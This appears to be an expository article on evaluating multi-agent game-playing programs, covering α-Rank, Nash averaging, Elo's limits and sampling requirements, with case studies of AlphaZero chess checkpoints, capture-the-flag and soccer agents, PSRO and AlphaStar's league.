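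By the same formula, the Leduc poker table would need about 886,000 samples per entry, where Tuyls and colleagues had 100. If its payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, about 1,300 would be enough. The actual range is 26 times as wide, and the number of samples needed grows with the square of the range, so the table needs 676 times as many.

That figure is for a precision of 0.05 chips, which is finer than needed to confirm the table's equilibrium. The closest alternative for either player is 0.45 chips worse than the equilibrium strategy, so errors below 0.22 chips could not change the result. By the same formula, keeping errors below that level takes about 46,000 samples per entry, a twentieth of the larger figure but still hundreds of times the number they had.

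*Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) further reduces the number of samples needed. It bases the bound on how much the results vary instead of on the widest range they could have. It also stops sampling table entries when the evidence so far shows they need no more samples. On a broad collection of computer-generated games, both changes gave the same guarantees with far fewer samples.

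## AlphaZero's training checkpoints at chess

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learns Go, chess or shogi entirely by playing against itself, starting from a network with random settings. The network guides a tree search much as AlphaGo's networks do. In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) saved 56 versions of the network, or checkpoints, at different stages of its chess training and tabulated how often each beat the others. If training had made the program steadily stronger, the last checkpoint would beat the other 55. To rank the checkpoints, they devised α-Rank, which scores each agent by the share of time that an imagined evolving population spends playing it.

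### Why not use a Nash equilibrium?

Nash averaging suits payoff tables for two players whose interests are directly opposed. In games with more players, or with interests that partly coincide, computer scientists generally regard computing an equilibrium as intractable. Such games can also have several equilibria. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other the cinema. Both going to the opera is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the cinema, and the definition of an equilibrium gives no reason to choose between them.

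Omidshafiei and colleagues also object that players who learn by trial and error may never reach an equilibrium. The populations in the cycle with Zen circle their equilibrium forever, and in some larger games the same equations produce chaotic behaviour. Long-run averages give little information about what the players are doing at any one time.

Only this last objection applies to the chess table. The table defines a two-player zero-sum game, so a computer can find an equilibrium quickly, and Nash averaging has a rule for choosing one if there are several.

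### A mutant in a population

α-Rank starts with a population of $m$ individuals who all play the same agent, say B. One individual then switches to another agent, A, and becomes a mutant. From then on, individuals compare themselves with one another at random, and each may copy the agent that the other plays. If A wins a share $p$ of its games against B, its advantage is $\Delta = p - (1-p)$, and a B player who meets an A player copies A with probability

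$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\Delta}}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly results influence copying. At $\alpha = 0$ the probability of copying is one half regardless of the results, while at a very large $\alpha$ individuals almost always copy the winner and almost never the loser.

New mutations are so rare that the population settles on one agent before the next mutant appears. While A and B compete, the odds that the number of A players falls rather than rises at the next change are always $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$ to 1. Starting from a single mutant, the probability that A takes over the whole population is therefore

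$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\Delta}+e^{-2\alpha\Delta}+\dots+e^{-(m-1)\alpha\Delta}} = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

If the two agents are evenly matched, the mutant takes over with probability $1/m$, where $m$ is the population size. That is 2% for the population of 50 that Omidshafiei and colleagues use in their small examples. With the same population and $\alpha = 1$, a mutant that wins 60% of its games takes over 18% of the time, and one that wins 40% takes over about once in 100,000 attempts.

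With $n$ agents in the table, each of the other $n-1$ is equally likely to be the next mutant. The population moves from agent to agent with fixed probabilities that depend only on which agent it plays now, so the process is a Markov chain. Over a long period, the share of time the population spends on each agent settles to a fixed value. These shares form the chain's stationary distribution and are the agents' α-Rank scores.

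If the players have different roles, α-Rank gives each role its own population, and each state of the chain combines one agent per role. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the method tractable because its computing time grows only polynomially with the number of these combinations. Yang (2019) objects in *α^α-Rank* that the number of combinations itself grows exponentially with the number of players; ten players with ten agents each have ten billion combinations. The chess ranking avoids this problem because it needs only one population and 56 states.

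### One dominant agent, and a cycle

With only two agents, the formula above makes the stronger one's share $e^{(m-1)\alpha\Delta}$ times the weaker one's. An agent that wins 60% of the games scores 0.73 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 1$. An agent that wins 51% reaches the same scores at ten times these values of $\alpha$. With more agents, the score of an agent that beats all the others also approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows, because no mutant can displace it.

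α-Rank gives the full version of AlphaGo a score of 1.0 and the other six versions 0.0, so it provides no more information about the order of the weaker versions than Nash averaging does.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors each agent gets exactly one third at every value of $\alpha$, since paper displaces rock as easily as scissors displaces paper and rock displaces scissors. A lopsided cycle is more revealing. In the earlier example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and C beats A 90% of the time. With a population of 50, the formula gives these scores:

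| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| $\alpha = 10$ | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Very large $\alpha$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

At moderate values of $\alpha$, the population stays longest with B because the only agent that beats B does so narrowly and usually fails to take over. At very large values, any winning mutant takes over, however narrow its advantage, so the choice between margins and log-odds makes no difference in this limit, although it greatly changed the equilibrium weights in the cycle with Zen.

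B wins about 57% of its games against a mixture that plays each agent a third of the time, so the equal scores shouldn't be used as probabilities for choosing which agent to play. No agent in the table beats the equilibrium mixture. Omidshafiei and colleagues accept this difference and say that α-Rank describes which agents survive, whereas an equilibrium prescribes how to play.

Markov–Conley chains define the large-$\alpha$ limit. In a graph with an arrow from each agent to every agent that beats it, a Markov–Conley chain is a group of agents in which every member can be reached from every other by following arrows, and no arrow leads out of the group. As $\alpha$ grows, all the score ends up inside such groups. A single-population table with no exact ties has only one, which is either a single unbeaten agent or a set of at least three agents that contains a cycle. Two agents cannot form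 a group on their own because the arrow between them points only one way.

Nobody can say in advance how large $\alpha$ has to be, so Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small value and raising it exponentially until the ranking stops changing.

### The chess ranking

They found the chess ranking fairly insensitive to $\alpha$. The top eight checkpoints were:

| Share of training completed | α-Rank score |
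|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.39 |
| 93.9% | 0.22 |
| 98.7% | 0.19 |
| 94.7% | 0.14 |
| 86.4% | 0.05 |
| 88.8% | 0.01 |
| 90.3% | 0.00 |
| 93.3% | 0.00 |

The most-trained checkpoint ranks first and most of the others near the top are also late ones, so longer training generally helped. But the checkpoint at 86.4% ranks above those at 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%. That alone doesn't imply a cycle, because training may have made the program a little weaker for a while.

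If the last checkpoint had beaten all the others in the table, α-Rank would have given it a score of 1 at a large enough $\alpha$, as it did for the full version of AlphaGo. A score of 0.39 at such an $\alpha$ means that the checkpoint lost to or tied with at least one of them. Exact ties are plausible in chess, where two strong programs can draw game after game, and α-Rank allows either of two tied agents to replace the other. If there were no ties, the measured results must contain a cycle, unless $\alpha$ was still too small to separate agents with very close results.

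Omidshafiei and colleagues also computed the most evenly spread Nash equilibrium at each stage of training, using only the checkpoints saved up to then. Both methods favoured recent checkpoints, although they ranked some of them differently. Under both, an older checkpoint sometimes dropped out and returned when later ones were added to the table, occasionally more than once. One would expect this if a new checkpoint lost to an old one that its immediate predecessors could beat, but small errors in the measured win rates could produce the same pattern.

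All 56 checkpoints come from AlphaZero's training, so even a table with no measurement error would not show how they perform against a program trained differently.

### False cycles

Suppose three checkpoints have a clear order: A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 51% and A beats C 52%. With no draws, the measured results form a cycle about 23% of the time with 100 games per pairing, 12% with 1,000 and 0.05% with 10,000. If the agents are equally strong, any three of them have a one in four chance of appearing to form a cycle. Since 56 checkpoints contain 27,720 possible trios, a table of 56 equal agents would contain about 6,900 false cycles on average.

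A single wrong result can be enough to change the whole ranking. Take four agents A, B, C and D, each of which truly beats all those after it in the alphabet. In the limit of large $\alpha$, A's score should be 1. Now suppose that, through bad luck, the measured table shows D narrowly beating A. The arrows then run from A to D, from D to B and C, from C to A and B, and from B to A, so the population can get from any agent to any other. The resulting scores are

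$$A = 0.4,\quad B = 0.3,\quad C = 0.1,\quad D = 0.2$$

A's score has fallen from 1 to 0.4, and D now ranks above C even though C beats D. The published chess scores are similar in that the top score is divided and an earlier checkpoint ranks in an unexpected place. This resemblance does not prove that the chess scores come from noise, but late checkpoints of one program are likely to be close in strength, and noise reverses results most easily between players of similar strength. The scores were published without confidence intervals, so they are weak evidence for true cycles in AlphaZero's chess.

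A Nash equilibrium can change just as abruptly, but its mixture is still guaranteed not to lose by much in the true payoff table, whereas α-Rank's scores come with no such guarantee.

### Ranking from incomplete results

Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, worked out how many games α-Rank needs. Let $K$ be the number of players, $|S|$ the number of combinations of agents, and $\Delta$ now the smallest difference between any two payoffs that a player has to compare. If payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$, the large-$\alpha$ ranking is exactly right with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the number of games for every combination exceeds

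$$\frac{8M^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S|K}{\delta}$$

Halving the smallest difference therefore quadruples the number of games. The number of agents matters much less, because it appears only inside the logarithm.

The single-population chess ranking is somewhat easier because it depends only on who wins each of the 1,540 pairings. By Hoeffding's inequality, which the theorem relies on, about 52,000 games per pairing are enough for 95% confidence that every winner is correct if the closest match is 51–49, and about 2,100 are enough if it is 55–45.

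At a smaller $\alpha$, scores change gradually with the win rates, and one reversed result distorts them less. In simulations, Rowland and colleagues needed on the order of 1,000 games per combination to get reasonably accurate scores for a table of ten simulated-soccer agents and for a three-player poker table, and they needed more as $\alpha$ increased. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the ranking steadier but also makes it depend again on the size of each win.

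Playing every pairing equally often wastes games on results that are already clear. Rowland and colleagues proposed ResponseGraphUCB, an algorithm that keeps a confidence interval for each payoff and plays further games only where two intervals still overlap. It cannot finish if two payoffs are equal, and close payoffs can use up all the games allowed. On the soccer table, which required 900 comparisons, the stricter versions of the algorithm used all 100,000 games allowed. Some of them got more comparisons wrong when set to require greater certainty, because they used most of their games on a few close pairings and left the rest unresolved. On randomly generated tables, looser versions needed roughly a tenth as many games and still made few errors.

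Rowland and colleagues also showed how to find the lowest and highest scores an agent could have in any table consistent with the confidence intervals. In the example with four agents, if only the match between A and D is in doubt, A's score lies between 0.4 and 1 and D's between 0 and 0.2. These ranges show that A is first and that the evidence for a cycle depends on one match.

Some uncertain results don't affect the scores, such as the 52% result between two of AlphaGo's weaker versions. The full version beats both and gets the whole score whichever of them is stronger. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) uses this by choosing the game expected to give the most information about the final ranking. Its method can also start from prior assumptions about the payoffs.

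### When Elo fails without a cycle

A poor fit to Elo ratings can occur without cycles, although researchers sometimes take it as a sign of them. Elo also requires results to be additive, meaning that log-odds add, which is equivalent to the earlier rule that odds multiply. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that when results are not additive, Elo can put players in the wrong order even if there is no cycle.

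Their example is a family of three-player games in which the best player wins narrowly against both of the others, while the second beats the third heavily. One case is:

| Win rate of row against column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A beats the other two, so the Nash equilibrium is A alone, and α-Rank gives A the whole score when $\alpha$ is large. But B wins more games in total, 1.40 per round compared with A's 1.10, and Elo ratings are fitted to total wins. If every pair plays equally often, the fitted ratings put B about 77 points above A and predict that B wins 61% of their games, although it actually wins 45%.

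The ratings also depend on who plays whom. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever results are not additive, at least two schedules of matches lead to different final ratings. In the example, even though each player's skill stays the same, A finishes 35 points ahead of B if every pair plays except A and C, but about 477 points behind B if every pair plays except A and B.

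Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength $u_i$ and a consistency $v_i$. If the game is transitive, the predicted win rate is

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v_i v_j (u_i-u_j)}}$$

A more consistent player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones more reliably. The model reproduces the table above with strengths of 2.01, 1.19 and 0 for A, B and C, and consistencies of 0.10, 2.47 and 1. A is the strongest, but its low consistency keeps all its matches close. A more general form of the model can also represent cycles.

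Bertrand and colleagues tested their model on tables of results from many games by hiding a fifth of the entries and predicting them from the rest. On average, it did better than both Elo and the multidimensional Elo of Balduzzi and colleagues, and it used fewer numbers per player than multidimensional Elo. On randomly generated tables, using more numbers per player made the predictions worse because the models were fitting noise. Noise also affected their analysis of online chess between strong human players, where the results looked fully transitive only when they excluded pairs with 80 or fewer games.

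Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested Elo's formula on eight large sets of results, including chess, Go and tennis, and rejected it on all of them. A transitive game can also fail this test, so the rejections are not evidence of cycles. Elo can still be useful for prediction. On tennis, with about 52 matches per player, its average prediction error was 0.624 (lower is better), compared with 0.637 for a multidimensional version and 0.682 for predictions from each pair's own record. On the card game Hearthstone, with only 27 competitors and about 4,600 games for each, Elo did worse than the other two methods, with an error of 0.690 compared with 0.685 for both. Tang and colleagues conclude that a model able to represent cycles needs dense data before it predicts better than a simple rating.

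### Ranking search algorithms in 2026

α-Rank is still in use. For *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, researchers at Google DeepMind had language models write and revise the code of tree-search algorithms, then compared the results with 15 established algorithms on more than 400 games. All 16 had the same knowledge of each game and 50 milliseconds per move, so the comparison was between their methods of search. Many of the games have more than two players or are not zero-sum, which is where the original objections to Nash equilibria apply in full.

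The researchers computed α-Rank separately for each game and treated each ranking as a ballot. They combined the ballots with Soft Condorcet Optimization, which fits one rating per algorithm so that the ratings contradict as few of the ballots' pairwise preferences as possible. This avoids averaging scores from games with different payoff scales, and a cycle in one game affects only that game's ballot.

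Averaged over five independent runs, the discovered algorithms had the highest rating on all four groups of games. Their closest comparison was with PUCT, the search rule used in AlphaZero:

| Group of games | Discovered algorithms | PUCT | Games in which the discovered algorithm ranked above PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 used during development | 509.3 | 503.9 | 65% |
| 19 held back for testing | 509.4 | 503.2 | 62% |
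| 360 generated by computer | 509.0 | 499.4 | 70% |
| 17 with trained neural networks | 508.9 | 508.1 | 53% |

The method compresses the ratings into a narrow band, so the percentages are easier to interpret. They give the share of games in which one algorithm ranked higher, regardless of the margin. The advantage over PUCT holds on games not used in development but disappears with trained neural networks, where the 53% has a standard error of 8 percentage points. In the limit of large $\alpha$, a ballot also does not rank the other 15 algorithms if one beats them all, just as it could not distinguish the weaker versions of AlphaGo.

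## Team agents in capture the flag and simulated soccer

In a team game, an agent's results depend on its teammates as well as its opponents, so its strength is harder to define than in Go or chess, where a single agent plays each side. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in teams of two and rated them with a version of Elo that sums the ratings of a team's members. Researchers at DeepMind later analysed some of these agents as an empirical game and reported a cycle that Elo ratings cannot represent.

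### How the agents learned

The agents play in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each team has a flag in its base. To score, a player picks up the other team's flag, carries it home and touches its own flag, which must still be there. Players can tag opponents with a laser-like weapon. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and returns to its base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. A program generates a new map for every game, either an indoor maze or hilly open ground, so players cannot rely on a memorised layout.

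Each agent sees only a small picture of the scene from its own position, along with the points it scores. It chooses among 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging, 4,500 times a game, and cannot talk to its teammate. A win or loss gives little information about which of those choices mattered, so the training procedure also rewards events along the way, such as capturing a flag or tagging an opponent, and adjusts the size of each reward to produce more wins.

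Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at once, matching each with teammates and opponents of similar skill from the same group. They used population-based training, which occasionally compared two agents and replaced a clearly weaker one with a copy of the stronger, sometimes with slightly changed rewards and learning settings.

The full system, For The Win (FTW), worked much better than ordinary self-play. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) plot the agents' ratings over 450,000 training games. An agent that learned by self-play from wins and losses alone stayed near the level of random play, with a rating of about 500. Self-play with the game's standard points as rewards levelled off below strong human players. FTW passed the average human after about 100,000 games and strong humans after about 180,000, and ended with a rating near 1,600.

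### Elo ratings for teams

The team formula assumes that a team is as strong as the sum of its members. If agents $a$ and $b$ play against $c$ and $d$, the predicted chance that $a$ and $b$ win is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_a + r_b - r_c - r_d)/400}}$$

where $r_i$ is the rating of agent $i$. When two copies of one agent meet two copies of another, the difference between them counts twice. A lead of 100 points per player becomes 200 points for the team, or a predicted win rate of 76%. The training procedure used this calculation to decide which agents to overwrite.

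Adding ratings greatly reduces the data needed. Thirty agents can form 465 teams of two, counting teams of two copies, and those teams have 107,880 possible pairings. The formula predicts the results of all of them from 30 numbers, one rating per agent. It also lets researchers rate a player who has only appeared in mixed teams, such as the human players in their tests.

One cost is familiar from the two-player formula, which cannot represent cycles.

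The other drawback applies only to teams. Suppose agent A is good at attacking and agent D at defending, and that a team with one of each wins 70% of its games against two attackers and 70% against two defenders. In the formula, the mixed team's lead over two attackers is $r_D - r_A$, and its lead over two defenders is $r_A - r_D$. These are negatives of each other, so if the formula predicts 70% for the first match, it must predict 30% for the second. If two attackers and two defenders are evenly matched, the best fit gives A and D the same rating and predicts 50% for every match. A developer would see no reason to field the mixed team, although it is the best of the three. In general, the formula rates a mixed team exactly halfway between the two teams made of copies, regardless of the results.

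Rating each pair of teammates as a unit would solve this problem but still could not represent cycles. A full table of win rates between teams could solve both problems, but with 30 agents and 150 games per pairing, it would require about 16 million matches.

Some evidence suggests that the FTW agents came to divide up the work. Midway through training they often followed their teammates, but later they mostly stopped, which Jaderberg and colleagues attribute to more complementary cooperation. However, their evaluation drew all four players of each game at random from the agents under test. The resulting ratings measure how well an agent does with a randomly chosen partner, which was the skill the researchers wanted to train, and do not identify the strongest team.

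### Games with and against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in five test tournaments of eight people each. Each person played seven games in random teams with other people and agents. They could not talk to one another and did not know which players were agents. Because seven games are too few to rate one person, Jaderberg and colleagues rated them in two groups, with the best fifth as "strong" and the rest as "average".

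A team of two FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans. People beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then with a probability of 5%. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

Part of this advantage came from speed and aim. The agents took 258 milliseconds on average to try to tag an opponent who came into view, compared with 559 for humans, and hit 80% of the time, compared with 48% for humans. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to roughly human levels, without retraining them, they still won more often than the humans did. For the 2019 version of the study, the researchers trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%.

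Human players are a useful test of the agents because they played no part in the training. But someone who plays seven games with changing teammates and opponents has little chance to find an agent's weaknesses, and undiscovered weaknesses don't affect its rating.

### Two testers look for a weakness

Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to play as a team against a fixed pair of FTW agents until they had learned the agents' habits. Unlike the tournament players, the testers could talk freely.

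The testers began on a single complex map that the agents had not seen in training. They played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, drew maps of those routes, and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. After six hours they could win consistently. The researchers then switched to a new map for every game, and the testers won only 25% of these games and drew 6.3%.

Accounts of the practice time differ. The main text of the 2018 preprint gives twelve hours of practice before the 25% result and does not mention the fixed map. Its supplement gives six hours for the fixed map and no separate figure for the changing maps. IEEE Spectrum, reporting on the version published in *Science* in 2019, also gives twelve hours in total and notes that the success on the fixed map appeared only in a supplementary document. The figures agree if the twelve hours include the six on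 the fixed map, but none of the accounts states this. DeepMind's summary of the *Science* version gives the testers' win rate as 30%, but against the agents with delayed vision.

Leaving the fixed map out of the main text makes the agents look harder to exploit than they were. The testers' 25% win rate may also come from only a few games. It would fit four wins and one draw in 16 games, or the same proportions in a longer series. With 16 games, the 95% confidence interval for their true win rate would run from 7% to 52%.

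The two results are compatible because they concern different games. Write $m_\omega(b, a)$ for the margin by which team $b$ beats the agents $a$ on map $\omega$. If the map changes every time, the agents' exploitability is the most that one team can win on average across maps, and

$$\max_b \; \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[m_\omega(b,a)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\max_b \; m_\omega(b,a)\right]$$

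The right-hand side allows a different opponent for each map, prepared only for that map. The testers showed that such preparation helps on one map. On changing maps they lost more games than they won, so their result sets no lower bound above zero on the left-hand side. It also does not show that the left-hand side is small, because two people with some hours of practice search for weaknesses much less thoroughly than a new agent trained for millions of games against the same fixed pair.

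A team's best response also depends on what its members are allowed to tell each other. Two teammates who cannot communicate, for example, cannot use a plan that requires one to tell the other where the opposing agents are. Two measurements of exploitability in a team game are therefore comparable only if they allow the same communication. Both should also let the whole team change its play, because a team may gain much when its members change together even if it would gain nothing from one member changing alone.

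### A cycle with a scripted program

The original study used only Elo and did not look for an equilibrium. According to Wellman and colleagues, Tuyls and other DeepMind researchers later used empirical games to evaluate agents in games including capture the flag, Go and StarCraft. Their capture-the-flag analysis, published in 2020, covers saved versions of the FTW agent and several rule-based programs. Every team consisted of two copies of the same program, so the results can reveal cycles between programs but not which programs work well together as teammates.

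The first table contained three versions of FTW, saved after 900 million, 1.3 billion and 1.7 billion training steps. Each version beat the earlier ones, so the equilibrium is the last version alone, and under the replicator equation it takes over the whole population. Each pair played between 157 and 174 games, enough for about 99% confidence that every measured win rate is within 0.15 of its true value. At that confidence, neither earlier version has a true win rate above 65% against the last one.

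The order broke down when the researchers replaced the earliest version with a rule-based program called Tauri. The 1.7-billion-step version beat the 1.3-billion-step version, which beat Tauri, but Tauri beat the 1.7-billion-step version. The equilibrium became a mixture of all three, and the population circled around it without settling. The 1.3-billion-step version, which had no weight in the first table, now has some because it is the only one that beats Tauri. By the three-agent rule, its share is proportional to the margin by which Tauri beats the 1.7-billion-step version.

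Elo ratings fitted to all the matches in the data hide this. They put the 1.7-billion-step version at 1648, the 1.3-billion-step version at 1546 and Tauri at 1520. These are ratings of whole teams, so the ordinary two-player formula gives the predictions:

| Pairing | Elo prediction for the first-named | Actual winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion steps against 1.3 billion | 64% | 1.7 billion steps |
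| 1.3 billion steps against Tauri | 54% | 1.3 billion steps |
| 1.7 billion steps against Tauri | 68% | Tauri |

In a table built from these predictions, the equilibrium is to play only the latest version. Someone who chose an agent by its rating would pick that version to play Tauri and strongly expect it to win, but it would lose more often than not.

As in the cycle with Zen, DeepMind's own agents fall into a clear order, and a program built differently disrupts it. The capture-the-flag cycle is more informative about training because two of its members are the same agent at different times. If the measured results are right, another 400 million steps made the agent better against its earlier self but turned its winning record against Tauri into a losing one, a decline that a table containing only FTW versions would have missed.

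The latest version and Tauri played 80 games, which is stronger evidence than the five games between Zen and AlphaGo's value version, but not conclusive. Two equally strong teams would each score between about 39% and 61% in 95% of such series, so Tauri's lead must be fairly large to rule out luck. The published analysis gives 67% confidence that all three win rates are accurate to within 0.15. This is cautious because it in effect treats every pairing as if it had only 80 games. Multiplying the separate bounds, as for AlphaGo, gives about 92%. The analysis also states its guarantee for the latest version alone, whereas the theorem applies to the equilibrium mixture.

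A supplementary plot in the publication counts against the claim that Tauri beats the later FTW version and loses to the earlier one. The plot shows two learners choosing between an FTW version and Tauri, and its caption reports a high weight on the later version and a low weight on the earlier one. If the claim were right, those weights should be reversed.

### Choosing test opponents in soccer

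Researchers could compare capture-the-flag agents with human players and the game's scripted programs. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that play team soccer in a simulated physical world, for which the researchers had neither human baselines nor ready-made tests. The agents learn independently, again with population-based training. The researchers wanted to know, among other things, whether competition between teams would lead to cooperation, and they needed suitable opponents to test this meaningfully.

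*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* evaluates soccer agents against previously trained agents that have nonzero probability in the Nash-averaging mixture. This prevents large numbers of similar or weak opponents from dominating the evaluation.

However, testing a new agent only against the support of a fixed equilibrium can miss its weaknesses. Suppose agent A beats every other agent in the collection, including agent E, so the support is A alone. A new agent, D, that beats A passes the test perfectly, even if it loses badly to E. The three agents would then form a cycle in which A beats E, E beats D and D beats A, but evaluators would find it only by playing D against E. To catch such cycles, they can play each new agent against all the old ones, add the results to the table and solve it again.

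Omidshafiei and colleagues later used simulated soccer as one of their test cases for α-Rank. Confirming any cycle among such agents could take a lot of data, because some results in the soccer table that Rowland and colleagues studied were close.

### Equilibria inside the training loop

Two soccer projects from 2021 used Nash averaging to guide training as well as evaluate its results. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) describes training in stages, where the best agent from one stage becomes the fixed opponent for the next. The candidates are copies saved every 10,000 time steps during the last fifth of training. Many of these copies are likely to play almost alike, and the researchers chose Nash averaging over Elo because redundant agents do not distort Nash ratings. Before the second and third stages, the best candidates play one-on-one matches against each other, and the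 agent with the highest Nash rating becomes the opponent.

Their payoff is the expected goal difference, which may not favour the agent with the higher win rate. An agent that beats an opponent 1–0 three times and loses to it 4–0 once has won 75% of the games but has a total goal difference of −1.

The selection rule also can't choose between agents in a cycle that tie for the highest Nash rating, so another rule has to break the tie. Whichever agent it picks, the next learner can beat that agent by copying the style of the cycle member that already does, and may then lose to another member of the cycle.

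*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) uses the equilibrium throughout the final stage of training, in which a population of simulated humanoid players learns the full game through matches between randomly drawn agents. Population-based training favours the agents with the highest Nash-averaging scores, whereas the capture-the-flag system used Elo.

The earlier cycle of A, B and C, in which Elo ratings put A last, shows why this choice could matter. Selection by Elo would tend to replace A with a copy of B, although A is the only agent that beats B. C would be next, because it loses to B. The population would end up with one style of play and no opponent able to expose its weakness. Nash averaging gives all three agents a score of zero, so there is no reason to replace any of them. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse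 among the limitations of their method.

Using Nash averaging to decide which agents to replace in population-based training has its own risk, because a tiny error in a measured win rate can sharply lower an agent's score. More games would correct the error on a leaderboard, but in training the system may already have overwritten the agent by then.

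## The AlphaStar league in StarCraft II

AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's base. Its training system regularly froze copies of its agents and kept every copy as a possible opponent, whereas population-based training overwrites weak agents. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) call this collection the league. After 44 days it held almost 900 saved players, which the researchers analysed as an empirical game.

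Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. Players see only what their own units can see, so they have to scout or guess what the opponent is building. DeepMind's research summary, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), compares three types of Protoss unit to rock, paper and scissors.

All AlphaStar agents start as copies of a network trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human play. That network alone played better than 84% of ranked human players. Reinforcement learning then rewards the agents for winning and penalises them for straying far from the imitated style of play. In small-scale tests, agents trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for agents that made full use of it.

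### Self-play and its alternatives

Plain self-play works well if strength is transitive. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that it relies on the assumption that a new version that beats the latest one also beats all earlier ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and so on indefinitely.

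Fictitious self-play trains the agent against all its past versions, each chosen equally often. In two-player zero-sum games, the agent's average strategy over training approaches a Nash equilibrium, but the agent plays many of its training games against old versions that it already beats almost every time.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general method that includes both approaches, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It builds an empirical game during training:

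1. Start with one agent that moves at random.
2. Play the agents against one another and record the results in a table.
3. Calculate a mixture of agents from the table.
4. Use reinforcement learning to train a new agent against opponents drawn from that mixture, which gives an approximate best response.
5. Add the new agent to the table and return to step 2.

The rule in step 3 determines the method. Putting all the weight on the newest agent gives iterated best response, which behaves much like self-play. Equal weights give fictitious play, and weights from a Nash equilibrium give an older method called double oracle.

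If each method starts with rock and can find exact best responses, putting all the weight on the newest agent makes training cycle through paper, scissors and rock. With equal weights, paper is the best response both to rock and to an even mix of rock and paper, so the method adds paper again before it finds scissors. With Nash equilibrium weights, the equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the next agent plays scissors. The equilibrium is then one third of each, which no strategy beats, so the search ends after two steps.

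Finding an equilibrium does not guarantee good training in a larger game. Lanctot and colleagues warn that an agent trained only against equilibrium strategies may play badly in situations those strategies never reach, so they give every agent in the table at least a small probability of being chosen. Balduzzi and colleagues add that if a mixture of the existing agents is already an equilibrium of the full game, no new agent can beat it and training stops, even if the agents are poor at punishing a weak opponent. Three agents that beat one another 55% of the time in a rock-paper-scissors cycle have the same equilibrium, an equal mixture of the three, as agents that do so 95% of the time, but the 95% group would win far more against an opponent who always played rock.

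Balduzzi and colleagues propose training each agent in the equilibrium's support only against those it beats or ties with, so that it builds on its strengths. In Colonel Blotto and a related game, this produced stronger groups of agents than training against the equilibrium, an even mixture of agents or the latest agent. Researchers are still developing PSRO, for example in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

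### How the league chose opponents

AlphaStar's league also trains approximate best responses to mixtures of saved players, but it does not use an equilibrium to choose them. Its main rule is prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours opponents that the agent finds difficult. If agent $A$ beats saved player $B$ with probability $p_{AB}$, it meets $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(p_{AB})}{\sum_C f(p_{AC})}$$

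where the sum covers all the players it could meet. The usual choice is $f(p) = (1-p)^k$, where a larger $k$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. A player that the agent always beats is never chosen. An alternative, $f(p) = p(1-p)$, favours opponents of similar strength, because an agent learns little from losing every game. For three possible opponents, the rules give these probabilities:

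| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Fictitious self-play | Hardest first ($k=1$) | Similar strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 3% | 14% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 72% |
| 5% | 33% | 63% | 14% |

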